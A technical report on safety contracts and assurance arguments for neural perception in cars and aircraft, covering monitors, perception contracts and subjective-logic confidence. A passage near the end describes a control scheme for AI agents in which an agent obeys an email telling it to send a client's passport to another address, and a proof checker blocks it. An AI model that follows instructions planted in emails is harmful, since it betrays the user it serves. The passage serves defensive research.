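Burton and Herd suggest requiring the network to detect all obstacles, human or not. This is easier to specify, but the car then has less information for predicting what an obstacle will do, because the network no longer has to distinguish a pedestrian, who may step into the road, from a bollard.

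### Assumptions about an open world

The assumptions have to describe the operating domain, and a car can measure some of it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines conditions for a self-parking car in physical units. For example, visibility is below 60 m in the worst class of fog, and heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm per hour. A runtime monitor can compare sensor readings with such limits.

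A program also learned tighter limits from simulated runs, with odd results. One learned rule accepts any visibility up to about 4.8 km and has no lower limit, so it would accept the thickest fog. Another rejects the same conditions if the vehicle lighting is brighter. These limits may fit the simulations without a physical reason, so somebody has to review them before they go into a contract.

Other assumptions have no sensor to check them. If the contract assumes that pedestrians look like those in the training data, the car would have to detect an unusual pedestrian to detect that the assumption had failed. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but Burton and Herd point out that it is hard to show how well it works, because such inputs are rare and nobody can define them precisely. An assumption may also stop being true a few years after the car goes on sale, for instance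 because electric scooters have become common.

Many analyses don't state such assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) examines published guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems and finds that safety guarantees come with assumptions about perception less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance do.

### Errors that remain after training

Any realistic network makes some mistakes, so the words "for every input" make the contract impossible to meet. Burton and Herd therefore accept a contract that holds often enough:

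P(G(i, M(i)) given A(i)) ≥ acceptance criterion

The probability refers to the mix of inputs that the car will meet on the road, but engineers have to estimate it from test images, which may have a different mix. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of the test images show night scenes, the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, which is correct for those images. For a car that meets 40% of its pedestrians at night, the miss rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

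An overall score also doesn't show why a network succeeds. Burton and colleagues trained a network on CityPersons, a set of street images, and looked for internal signals that respond to the lower half of the body. In ten parts of the network, these signals were active 80–85% of the time for ordinary images and 5–25% of the time after they masked the lower half of each pedestrian. Such a network might have trouble with people behind parked cars, and a test set with few such people would not reveal the problem. The experiment measured internal signals, not missed detections, so it only shows where to test further. The network still detected the masked woman in the paper's example image.

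### Why probabilities complicate composition

Ordinary guarantees are easy to combine, as when the delays of the radio and the filter added up to 90 ms. Now suppose that a system has ten components and each meets its guarantee in 99% of drives. The union bound states that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities:

P(at least one fails) ≤ 10 × 1% = 10%

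All ten guarantees therefore hold together in at least 90% of drives, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. If all the components fail in the same drives, it is 99%. The bound quickly becomes too weak to be useful as components are added, and for 100 such components it is 0%.

The percentages also have to measure the same thing. At ten images a second, a detector that is right in 99% of images gets about 360 wrong in an hour, so it is not right throughout 99% of drives.

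The probability that a contract holds can be defined in two ways. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, counts a run as a success if the assumptions imply the guarantees, so a run in which the assumptions fail also counts as a success. Burton and colleagues consider only inputs that meet the assumptions. If the assumptions hold in 10% of runs and the guarantees hold in half of those, the first definition gives 95% and the second gives 50%, so a supplier could quote either number for the same component.

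The benefit of redundant components depends on how their errors correlate, as with the two braking channels. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a "hard" input is likely to make both channels fail. Suppose a tenth of pedestrians are hard to see, and each of two detectors misses 10% of these and none of the others. Each detector then misses 1% of all pedestrians. Even if their errors on the hard cases are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one pedestrian in 1,000. This is ten times the rate given by multiplying their overall miss rates, because the same pedestrians are hard for both detectors to see.

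### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input looks almost the same to a person as an ordinary one, but makes the network give a completely different answer, often with high confidence. Suppose the detector's contract assumes daylight, a working camera and noise that changes no pixel by more than 2 of its 255 brightness levels. Random noise of that size may have no effect, but an attacker who can alter the image may find a pattern of changes, each within 2 levels, that makes the network miss a pedestrian. The detector would then break its guarantee even though the image met every assumption in the contract.

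A probabilistic guarantee does not rule this out. Random noise almost never forms such a pattern, so the detector can meet a 99.9% guarantee on ordinary images while the attacker succeeds every time. A second copy of the network may fail on the same pattern, as the identical channels do in the section on attacks.

Engineers could add the assumption that nobody has manipulated the image, but the car may be unable to check this. A better option is to prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that such proofs cover small changes around particular images, and that the methods don't yet scale to many networks used in industry. A proof about the images in a test set also doesn't show how the network responds to small changes around a new image from the camera.

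### Known and unknown scenarios

Insufficiencies in a design, which ISO 26262 leaves out, are the subject of ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, and sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, match the four resulting types to the parts of a contract:

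| Scenario | Assumptions | Guarantees | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe | Hold | Met | It detects an adult crossing in daylight |
| Known unsafe | Hold | Broken | It misses a person half hidden by a van |
| Unknown safe | Fail | Met | It detects a person in unexpectedly thick smoke |
| Unknown unsafe | Fail | Broken | It misses a person in that smoke |

The table's categories match SOTIF's only approximately. If a person in a bear costume crosses the road on a clear day, all the written assumptions may hold even though nobody considered the case. This scenario would count as known in the table but is unknown under SOTIF.

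Known and unknown hazardous scenarios need different work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers test the system against the known scenarios and change the design if the remaining risk is too high. They then search for unknown ones and add each one they find to the known list. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario they haven't found. This estimate is the hardest part to support because the evidence doesn't include those scenarios. SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks, so adversarial inputs need a separate security analysis.

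### The AMLAS argument, stage by stage

SOTIF sets goals but leaves each company to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Researchers at the University of York offer a method for this called AMLAS, which they first published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, each with a GSN argument pattern. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a network that detects stop signs:

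1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide what the car needs from the component, whatever technology it uses. Here it must detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 m.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these needs into measures for a network. The example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. It must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
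3. **Data.** They show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example's images come from Germany although the car is for British roads, so the engineers remove signs that Britain doesn't use. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain.
4. **Learning.** They train many candidate networks, choose one and record the reasons for each decision in a log.
5. **Verification.** A separate process tests the chosen network on difficult images that the developers have not used, such as obscured signs in fog and low light.
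6. **Deployment.** They repeat tests on the car's own computer, which stores the network's weights less precisely, and plan how to monitor the assumptions in use.

The claims at the bottom of the patterns show what the finished argument depends on:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The network's requirements express what the car needs | Expert review or simulation |
| The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Statistics for balance and coverage, judgement for relevance |
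| The type of network and the training process are appropriate | Judgement, recorded in the log |
| The network meets its requirements on the test data | Test results |
| The test data are sufficient for the intended use | Judgement, with a written justification |
| Formally stated properties hold | Proof, where the methods can handle the network |
| The company will manage violated assumptions during operation | Monitoring plans and judgement |

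Only one of these claims can be proved. In the example, completeness requires images of every viable combination of conditions. The listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage give up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each type of sign, and the list doesn't include snow.

If engineers average over all frames, a network can meet the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames and still miss one sign in twenty in every frame that shows it. The car then drives past that sign. Several frames show the same sign, which provides redundancy, but their errors are correlated because the same dirt or branch can cover the sign in each of them.

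Paterson and colleagues leave open how to choose precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the required qualities of the data and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid. They also stress that AMLAS covers only the learned component, so engineers have to combine it with a method for the whole system, such as SOTIF.

In 2024, ISO published the car industry's own document on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It combines the concerns of ISO 26262 and SOTIF for AI components, covering inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, and adds guidance on AI-specific matters such as managing datasets. Burton and Herd describe SOTIF as its basis, and Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS supported its development. A common argument structure doesn't settle which evaluation methods are sufficient, and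 shortly before the document's publication, Herd and colleagues wrote that neither industry nor researchers agreed on this.

### When the component keeps changing

Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so the old test results may no longer describe the component in the car, even though its written contract stays the same. A new version might detect more pedestrians overall but miss wheelchair users whom the old one detected. Records of safe operation have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues note that statistical arguments from such records usually assume that neither the system nor its environment changes.

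*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for AI more generally, including language models. Of the 112 studies it reviews, at most a tenth connect the claims in a safety case to monitoring and management decisions after deployment. Many studies also claim that a system is no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. With language models, developers may discover a capability only after training, and an outside supplier may change the model without telling the company that uses it.

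Lee and colleagues propose templates in which each claim includes its conditions, its standard of comparison and the events that require a new check. One of their four patterns supports the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". It requires a controlled update process, a comparison with the previous version and safety indicators that stay within preset limits. Under this pattern, retraining a pedestrian detector would be an explicit reason to reopen the argument.

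The comparison in this pattern is too lenient, because it requires only that the test show no statistically significant decline. If the old detector misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians and the new one misses 15 of another 1,000, the difference is not significant, even though the new one may miss 50% more pedestrians. With a small enough test, almost any update would pass. Another of their patterns has a better rule, which requires the developer to show with a stated confidence that any decline is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand.

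They demonstrate that second pattern on a system for evaluating government tenders, in which a language model replaces one of two human reviewers. In 200 synthetic cases, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% with the model and 3.0% with two people. If the rate counts tenders, the difference is less than half a tender, so it is no evidence of an improvement. Agreement is a weak substitute for correctness, since two reviewers can agree on a bad score. The case shows how to fill in the template, but it gives little evidence of whether the method would work where an error can injure someone.

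### The case for keeping contracts

Some engineers think these problems make specification and evidence harder but leave the modular method intact. Ordinary components also have vague requirements and unlisted assumptions, as the Ariane 5 software and the platooning trucks showed. In Burton and colleagues' approach, the argument for the network only has to show that the network meets its contract often enough. A separate argument for the whole car establishes that the assumptions are valid and the guarantees sufficient. The contracts for the brakes, the radio and the gateway do not change.

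*CUBICS* (2026) goes further by giving a learned component a separate contract for each situation in its operating domain. One component's guarantees feed into the next one's assumptions, so engineers don't have to build a single, fragile statistical model of the whole system. For example, a detector could have a strong guarantee for clear days and a weaker one for rain at night, and the car could slow down when only the weaker one applies.

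This view is convincing about the structure of the argument, but the evidence is still hard to get. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also uses contracts for perception, but the real perception system is too complex for a proof, so the paper uses recorded inputs and outputs to check whether the network conforms to them. Using a separate contract for each situation also leaves less data for each one. If engineers spread 10,000 test images evenly over the 1,728 combinations in the stop-sign example, each combination gets about six.

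The neighbouring components may also need new contracts. A brake controller that assumes perfect detection guarantees nothing once the detector misses a pedestrian. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* covers an analysis that proves safety on the weaker assumption that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A controller with such a contract can tolerate a detector's mistakes if the engineers can show that the mistakes don't come in long runs.

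## Contracts on what a perception network may output

A car's controller receives only a few numbers that a neural network has estimated from the camera image, such as the distance to the car ahead. Nobody can list every way a car may look in a picture, but engineers can calculate which errors in the estimated distance would cause a crash. Several research groups therefore write contracts for the network's outputs.

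### Computing the weakest assumption

Păsăreanu and colleagues model a vehicle's controller and motion, but leave the camera and the perception network out of the analysis. They then compute every sequence of network estimates that would keep the vehicle safe. This set is the weakest assumption, which takes the place of A in the proof rule from the second section.

The model is a finite state machine whose steps are the network's estimates, the controller's commands and the changes in the vehicle's true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the vehicle is safe when every estimate is right, which rules out errors in the controller itself. The algorithm then has five steps:

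1. Let the estimates take any value, and mark every state in which the vehicle breaks a safety limit as an error.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If the vehicle can get from a state to an error before the next estimate arrives, mark that state as an error too, because no estimate can prevent it.
3. Group the states that the same sequence of labels can lead to. If a group contains an error, treat the whole group as an error.
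4. Permit any sequence that cannot occur in the model, since it does no harm.
5. Delete the errors and the steps that lead to them. The remaining sequences are the weakest assumption.

If the labels include both the estimates and the vehicle's true state, the result gives requirements for the network. A runtime monitor needs a version with estimates alone, because it can't observe the true state. That version can be stricter, since it has to forbid every sequence of estimates that might be unsafe.

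### An aircraft on a taxiway

The case study is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

The coarsest model divides the position into left, centre and right bands, with the centre band reaching 2.7 m either side of the line. It divides the heading into left, straight and right, where "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees. The network can therefore give nine different estimates. If the aircraft is in the right band and heading right, one of the derived requirements permits only three of them:

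- right band, heading right
- right band, heading straight
- centre band, heading right

The controller turns left for these estimates and no others in the model. Going straight or turning right would break a safety limit. The requirement therefore allows some wrong estimates, even though they would lower an ordinary accuracy score.

Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and built a model from them. In this model, the network estimates position correctly 60.2% of the time when the aircraft is in the right-hand band, and heading correctly 51.6% of the time when the aircraft is heading right. The model treats the two errors as independent, so both estimates are correct about 31% of the time. The same rates imply that the network meets the derived requirement about 74% of the time, which leaves a dangerous estimate in roughly one case in four.

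The algorithm produces small assumptions. In the coarsest model, the assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 101 position bands, it has 301 states against 92,709. That calculation took 81.5 seconds on a laptop, up from 2.9 seconds with half as many bands, and could take far longer for much finer models. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that lead to the same decision.

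The assumption is small because it needs only one state for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. The estimates determine the commands, which determine exactly how the modelled aircraft moves, so a monitor can calculate the aircraft's position from its starting point and the estimates. But a real aircraft may skid on a wet surface or drift in the wind, which would make the calculated position wrong. The safety proof applies only if the model describes the aircraft's motion correctly.

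In a GSN argument, the derived requirements can support the goal that the network's requirements express what the vehicle needs. The AMLAS method in the previous section relies on expert review or simulation for this goal. Engineers can instead cite a proof that a network meeting all the derived requirements would keep the modelled aircraft safe. They still need tests to support the separate goal that the network meets those requirements.

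### What the monitor costs

Engineers can also enforce the weakest assumption while the aircraft is moving. A monitor compares each estimate with the permitted sequences and aborts the run if the estimate is forbidden. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to confirm that the modelled aircraft never breaks either limit when this monitor is running. The result doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so it also covers wrong estimates caused by an attacker altering the image.

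They then calculated how often the monitor would abort a run. As runs get longer, the probability tends to 1, though it rises more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks they compared. To see why, suppose the monitor triggers on each estimate with an independent probability p. The probability that it triggers at least once in n estimates is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 1,000, this probability is 63% after 1,000 estimates and over 99% after 5,000. At one estimate per second, the aircraft would probably stop within 17 minutes and almost certainly within an hour and a half. It might then block the taxiway until a pilot took over. A more accurate network would make stops rarer, and an independent position sensor might let the aircraft continue. Relaxing the monitor would also reduce the stops, but the proof would no longer hold.

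The trigger rate also depends on the conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A stop rate calculated from mostly bright images would be far too optimistic at night. Watson and colleagues also object that engineers cannot use a contract of this kind to determine how safe the system is when the network breaks it. They instead calculate a separate probability of error for each lighting condition.

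The model ends the run as soon as the monitor triggers, but a real aircraft keeps rolling and may leave the taxiway before it stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that the aircraft is 5 m to the right of the line, heading 20 degrees to the right of it, and needs 10 m to stop. It moves another 10 × sin 20° ≈ 3.4 m to the right and stops 8.4 m from the line, outside the limit. The monitor can support the goal that the aircraft stays on the taxiway whatever the network outputs, but the argument also needs the goal that the aircraft can stop in time wherever the monitor may trigger.

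### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption is the same for every network, good or bad. A perception contract, an idea developed in Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, also takes account of the errors that a particular network makes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives a set of possible estimates M(x) for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

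- **Conformance:** in every state x and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe if its controller may receive any estimate in M(x).

For example, if the car ahead is 20 m away, the contract might permit estimates from 18 to 23 m. The controller then has to keep a safe gap even if the estimate is 23 m. A wider range makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove. If both conditions hold, the real system is safe as long as the vehicle stays in states the contract covers.

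Li and colleagues' algorithm fits the contract to data. It samples true states and environments, records the network's estimates, and fits a centre and a radius for M(x). It then calculates every position the vehicle could reach with estimates in M(x). If some of these positions are unsafe, it splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the environments with the largest errors, and tries again. If all the positions reachable at some moment are unsafe, it reports a counterexample.

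Real networks rarely conform every time, so the algorithm accepts a conformance rate. To keep the measured rate within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ, it takes

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, n is about 34,500. The formula assumes that the contract was fixed before the samples were drawn, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to those samples. A separate test set is therefore better evidence of conformance.

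### Automated landing

Li and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 km away. A neural network finds key points on the runway in the camera image, and a standard algorithm calculates the aircraft's position from them. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary.

The algorithm used about 40,000 samples and needed 12 rounds to find lighting conditions in which it could prove the landing safe for conforming estimates. It excluded some conditions with almost normal ambient light because glare from the sun hid the key points, although the same sun angle helped in dimmer light. Such results could give the landing system's contract a tested assumption about lighting that an engineer might not have guessed.

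A second case study used a simulated racing drone that flies through gates in varying fog and light. Li and colleagues then ran fresh simulations of both systems:

| Result | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance on the samples used to fit the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during simulated flights in the approved conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the approved conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
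| Unsafe flights in the excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The proof requires every estimate to conform to the contract. Each simulated landing produced about 1,000 estimates, so a conformance rate of 98.6% means about 14 of them did not conform. The proof therefore does not strictly cover a typical landing. One of the 30 aircraft left the range of positions that the algorithm calculated, although it stayed in the corridor. Thirty safe landings are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

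A GSN argument should keep the proof and the measurements apart:

- **Goal:** the aircraft stays in the corridor in the approved lighting conditions.
  - **Goal:** it stays there if every estimate conforms to the perception contract.
    - **Solution:** the calculation of reachable positions.
  - **Goal:** the estimates conform often enough.
    - **Solution:** conformance measurements on separate test data.
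  - **Goal:** the aircraft tolerates the estimates that do not conform.
    - **Solution:** simulated landings.

The argument must also assume that the test images resemble those the aircraft will encounter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee makes sense only if the distribution of conditions stays the same after deployment.

### Correcting estimates during operation

A vehicle cannot look up M(x) while it is moving, because it doesn't know the true state x. An inverse perception contract instead takes an estimate and gives a set that should contain the true value. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a second neural network to produce this set. The training penalises large sets, because a set of every possible value would always contain the true one but would be useless.

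They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to land within 5 cm of the centre of a pad in each horizontal direction. On test data, the set missed the pad's true position less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used the set, but failed with a baseline controller that ignored the uncertainty. The second network is also a learned component, so its reliability must again be measured.

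*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses such sets for a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. The correction program picks the riskiest state in the set, such as the shortest plausible distance, and the controller acts as if that state were true. The paper proves that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and any command that is safe in one state is also safe in a less risky one.

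The condition on commands is reasonable for distance, since braking hard enough for a gap of 10 m is also hard enough for a gap of 20 m. It is doubtful for steering, because the paper's example measures risk by the distance from the centre of the lane, but a right turn may be safe at the left edge and dangerous near the right edge.

The experiment covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios and left its lane or crashed in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 (73%) safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. On data not used for training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The paper traces the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the set.

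The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. The results may differ because each controller takes the car into different positions, while the training data came from a single safe controller. A safety case should therefore not reuse the conformance figure if the controller changes, even if the network stays the same. The experiment can support a goal that the correction reduces the effect of perception errors in the tested conditions, but not a goal that it prevents accidents.

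### Safety filters outside the network

Engineers can also put a simple, verified component after the learned one to override the main channel when something is wrong, as in the Monitor-Actuator pattern. *ScenicProver* demonstrates this with automatic emergency braking, where a filter replaces the normal throttle command with full braking whenever the measured distance is below a limit. The paper proves this property of the filter in the proof assistant Lean.

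The filter still needs a correct distance. The car takes the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera with a learned perception system. If the radar and laser readings are both within 1 m of the true distance, the median is too, however wrong the camera is. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy for cars above a certain width and the laser's accuracy in air without rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the median's accuracy can be proved from these guarantees. Otherwise, the evidence comes from simulation.

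The tool combines the proofs, tests and assumptions into an assurance case that shows which evidence supports each claim. A proof can support the goal that the filter brakes at short measured distances, but only test results can support the goal that the measurement is accurate in snow. The strength of the brakes is an assumption, which outside tests are expected to justify. The simulated camera only adds a little random noise to the true distance, so the study doesn't show how well the method handles a real network's errors.

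The proofs for the braking system took significant time to write by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for a similarly complex drone example in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs, as Rocq does for ACCORD.

A filter or monitor also needs a quantity to check, such as a distance or a heading. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes systems that act directly on a network's internal representation and may never calculate such a quantity. It calls writing formal specifications for these representations an open challenge, and proposes a way to specify and monitor the systems' behaviour.

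### Proof-carrying contracts for AI agents

An AI agent that makes bookings or payments raises a similar problem, because nobody can prove what a language model will decide to do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) proposes checking each of the agent's actions instead. Before the agent can use a tool, it must supply a formal proof that the action respects the agreed limits. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct. The agent has no other way to act on anything the contract protects.

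In their example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a family. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. When an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, the agent tries to obey but cannot prove that the address is an approved recipient. The Airlock therefore blocks the transfer without needing to recognise the email as an attack.

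For each action, the agent must prove two things about every state that respects the limits and matches the information it can see:

- The tool's model covers this action in that state.
- Every state that the model allows during the action also respects the limits.

Without the first condition, an action outside the model would pass trivially, because the model would contain no states in which it could do harm. The proof must also allow for changes that happen while the Airlock is checking it. This approach can be more flexible than a list of permitted actions. For example, the agent can divide the budget among hotels without a separate limit for each payment.

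A fallback control routine runs while the agent prepares its next request. It waits unless the limits are about to be broken, in which case it corrects the situation or ends the contract, for instance with a refund. If the agent cannot find a proof, its action doesn't run. As with the taxiing monitor, the system can remain safe without finishing its task.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold at every moment after the contract starts, even if the agent is malicious, and they give formal definitions and proofs in Lean. The result assumes that the proof checker is sound, the tool models cover everything that can happen, the control routine starts and stays within the limits, and the Airlock runs as specified. The guarantee extends from the Airlock's records to the world if the records also describe the world correctly and the written limits capture the protection people want.

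Ciliberto and colleagues arrange these assumptions in an illustrative assurance case and label each one as proved, assigned to a named party, mitigated by measures such as monitoring, or accepted as a risk. GSN's assumption symbol doesn't record this information. In a GSN argument, the theorem could support the goal that the agent's actions keep the recorded state within the limits, but the accuracy of the records would need its own goal and evidence. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the necessary proofs in time or how much useful work the agents complete.

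An AI model may produce the hotel ratings from photos and reviews, in which case the argument again depends on a learned judgement, because the contract assumes they are correct. The agent can then prove that a hotel has a recorded rating of 8, but not that the family will find it clean. A car that had to prove each braking command would have the same difficulty, and far less time to find a proof. The proof would start from the recorded distance to the car ahead, and engineers would still need conformance tests to show that the recorded distance was close to the real one.

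## Probabilistic contracts and confidence in the argument

A conformance test produces a success rate, but the rate alone does not show how much evidence supports it. A network that finds 49 of 50 road signs and one that finds 4,900 of 5,000 both score 98%, although the first result could easily be due to chance. Engineers also have to combine such rates with unmeasured quantities, such as the probability that a contract's assumptions hold. Subjective logic, a calculus that Audun Jøsang set out in a 2016 book, offers a way to represent the amount of evidence behind a rate and to combine the rate with these unmeasured quantities.

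### Subjective opinions

A subjective opinion divides one unit of confidence in a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, so that b + d + u = 1. If r observations support the claim and s contradict it, then

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

An opinion also has a prior a, the probability that the claim gets before there is any evidence. The usual choice is 0.5. The expected probability of the claim is

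E = b + a × u

The prior therefore determines how much of the uncertain part counts in the claim's favour.

| Signs found | b | d | u | E with a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,900 of 5,000 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 98.0% |
| 49 of 50 | 0.942 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 96.2% |
| 0 of 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 33.3% |
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50.0% |

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is. The lower end of its central 95% interval is a more cautious estimate than E.

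### One branch for each state of the assumptions

An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once an assumption fails. Herd and colleagues propose a GSN argument that covers this case as well:

- **Goal:** the system meets its safety requirements.
  - **Sufficiency goal:** it meets them when the assumptions hold.
  - **Resilience goal:** it still meets them when the assumptions fail.

If A means that the assumptions hold and G that the guarantees do, the law of total probability connects the branches:

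P(G) = P(A) × P(G given A) + P(not A) × P(G given not A)

The conditional deduction operator in subjective logic does the same calculation with opinions. The resilience branch is the place to argue about the unknown scenarios in SOTIF.

Herd and colleagues use the example of a motorway autopilot that must return control to the driver at roadworks, so it has to recognise construction signs. A neural network found 500 of 510 such signs in test images. The contract assumes that the camera works and that noise and weather stay within the specification. Nobody had measured how often this is true, so they converted the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into an opinion. The resilience claim is that the car has measures to detect a violated assumption and switch the function off. There was no evidence for this claim, so the opinion on it is entirely uncertain.

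| Claim | b | d | u | E | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Resilience | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| The assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| Top claim | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

### Where the 98% comes from

The last row doesn't follow from the expected values above it. Putting those into the formula gives

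0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94

The difference comes from the prior. A belief of 0.890 and an uncertainty of 0.092 give an expected value of 0.98 only if the top claim's prior is about 0.98. Herd and colleagues do not state this prior, but one rule reproduces it. The rule gives the top claim and both branches the same prior p, and requires p to equal the average of the two branches' expected values:

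p = ½ × (0.9766 + 0.0039p) + ½ × p

The solution is p = 500/510, or 0.980, which also reproduces the reported lower bound of 0.896. The resilience branch contributes only p, so it does not affect the solution. In effect, the calculation assumes that the car handles construction signs as well with a faulty camera as with a working one.

Both branches now have an expected value of 98%, so the top claim does too, however doubtful the assumptions are. But its lower bound would drop to about 74% if the assumptions had only a 10% chance of holding.

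A reviewer can see how much depends on the resilience claim by trying other values for it:

| If the assumptions fail, the system | Expected confidence | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Works as well as before | 98% | 1 in 50 |
| Works half the time | 94% | 1 in 16 |
| Never works | 89% | 1 in 9 |

The reported figure is therefore close to the highest that this evidence allows. With a prior of 0.5 for the top claim, the lower bound would be about 80% instead of 90%. A reviewer should ask for the prior behind any expected value, and for evidence about the resilience claim before relying on the top claim. The formula uses the probability that the system stays safe when an assumption fails, so showing that the car has a monitor isn't enough.

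It is also unclear what the 98% measures. The requirement is that the function does not miss construction signs, and ten misses have shown this to be false. The belief of 0.977 describes how often the network finds a sign, not how likely the requirement is to be true. Requiring a minimum detection rate would avoid the confusion. Under the same Beta distribution, the data give over 99% confidence that the network finds at least 95% of signs, but less than 2% confidence that it finds at least 99%.

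### A guarantee for each situation

An overall rate can hide the conditions in which a network does badly. *CUBICS* therefore keeps a separate opinion for each situation. In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, its estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles. A second experiment used an object detector and 10,000 images of road traffic, with these results for people:

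| Situation | Found | Missed | u | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 25.0% |

The detector found 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk (23%), and the prior of 0.5 raises the estimate to 25%. A prior of 0.1 would give 22% and one of 0.9 would give 28%, while the estimate for clear days would hardly change.

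The 95% interval for recall in fog is roughly 10% to 44%. If the observations are independent, the detector is almost certainly worse in fog than on a clear day. The observations may not be independent, because several of the 22 people could be in the same picture. *CUBICS* lists fog among the situations where recall appears adequate but needs more testing, which doesn't fit a recall of 25%. An engineer should treat fog as a probable weakness of the detector as well as a gap in the data.

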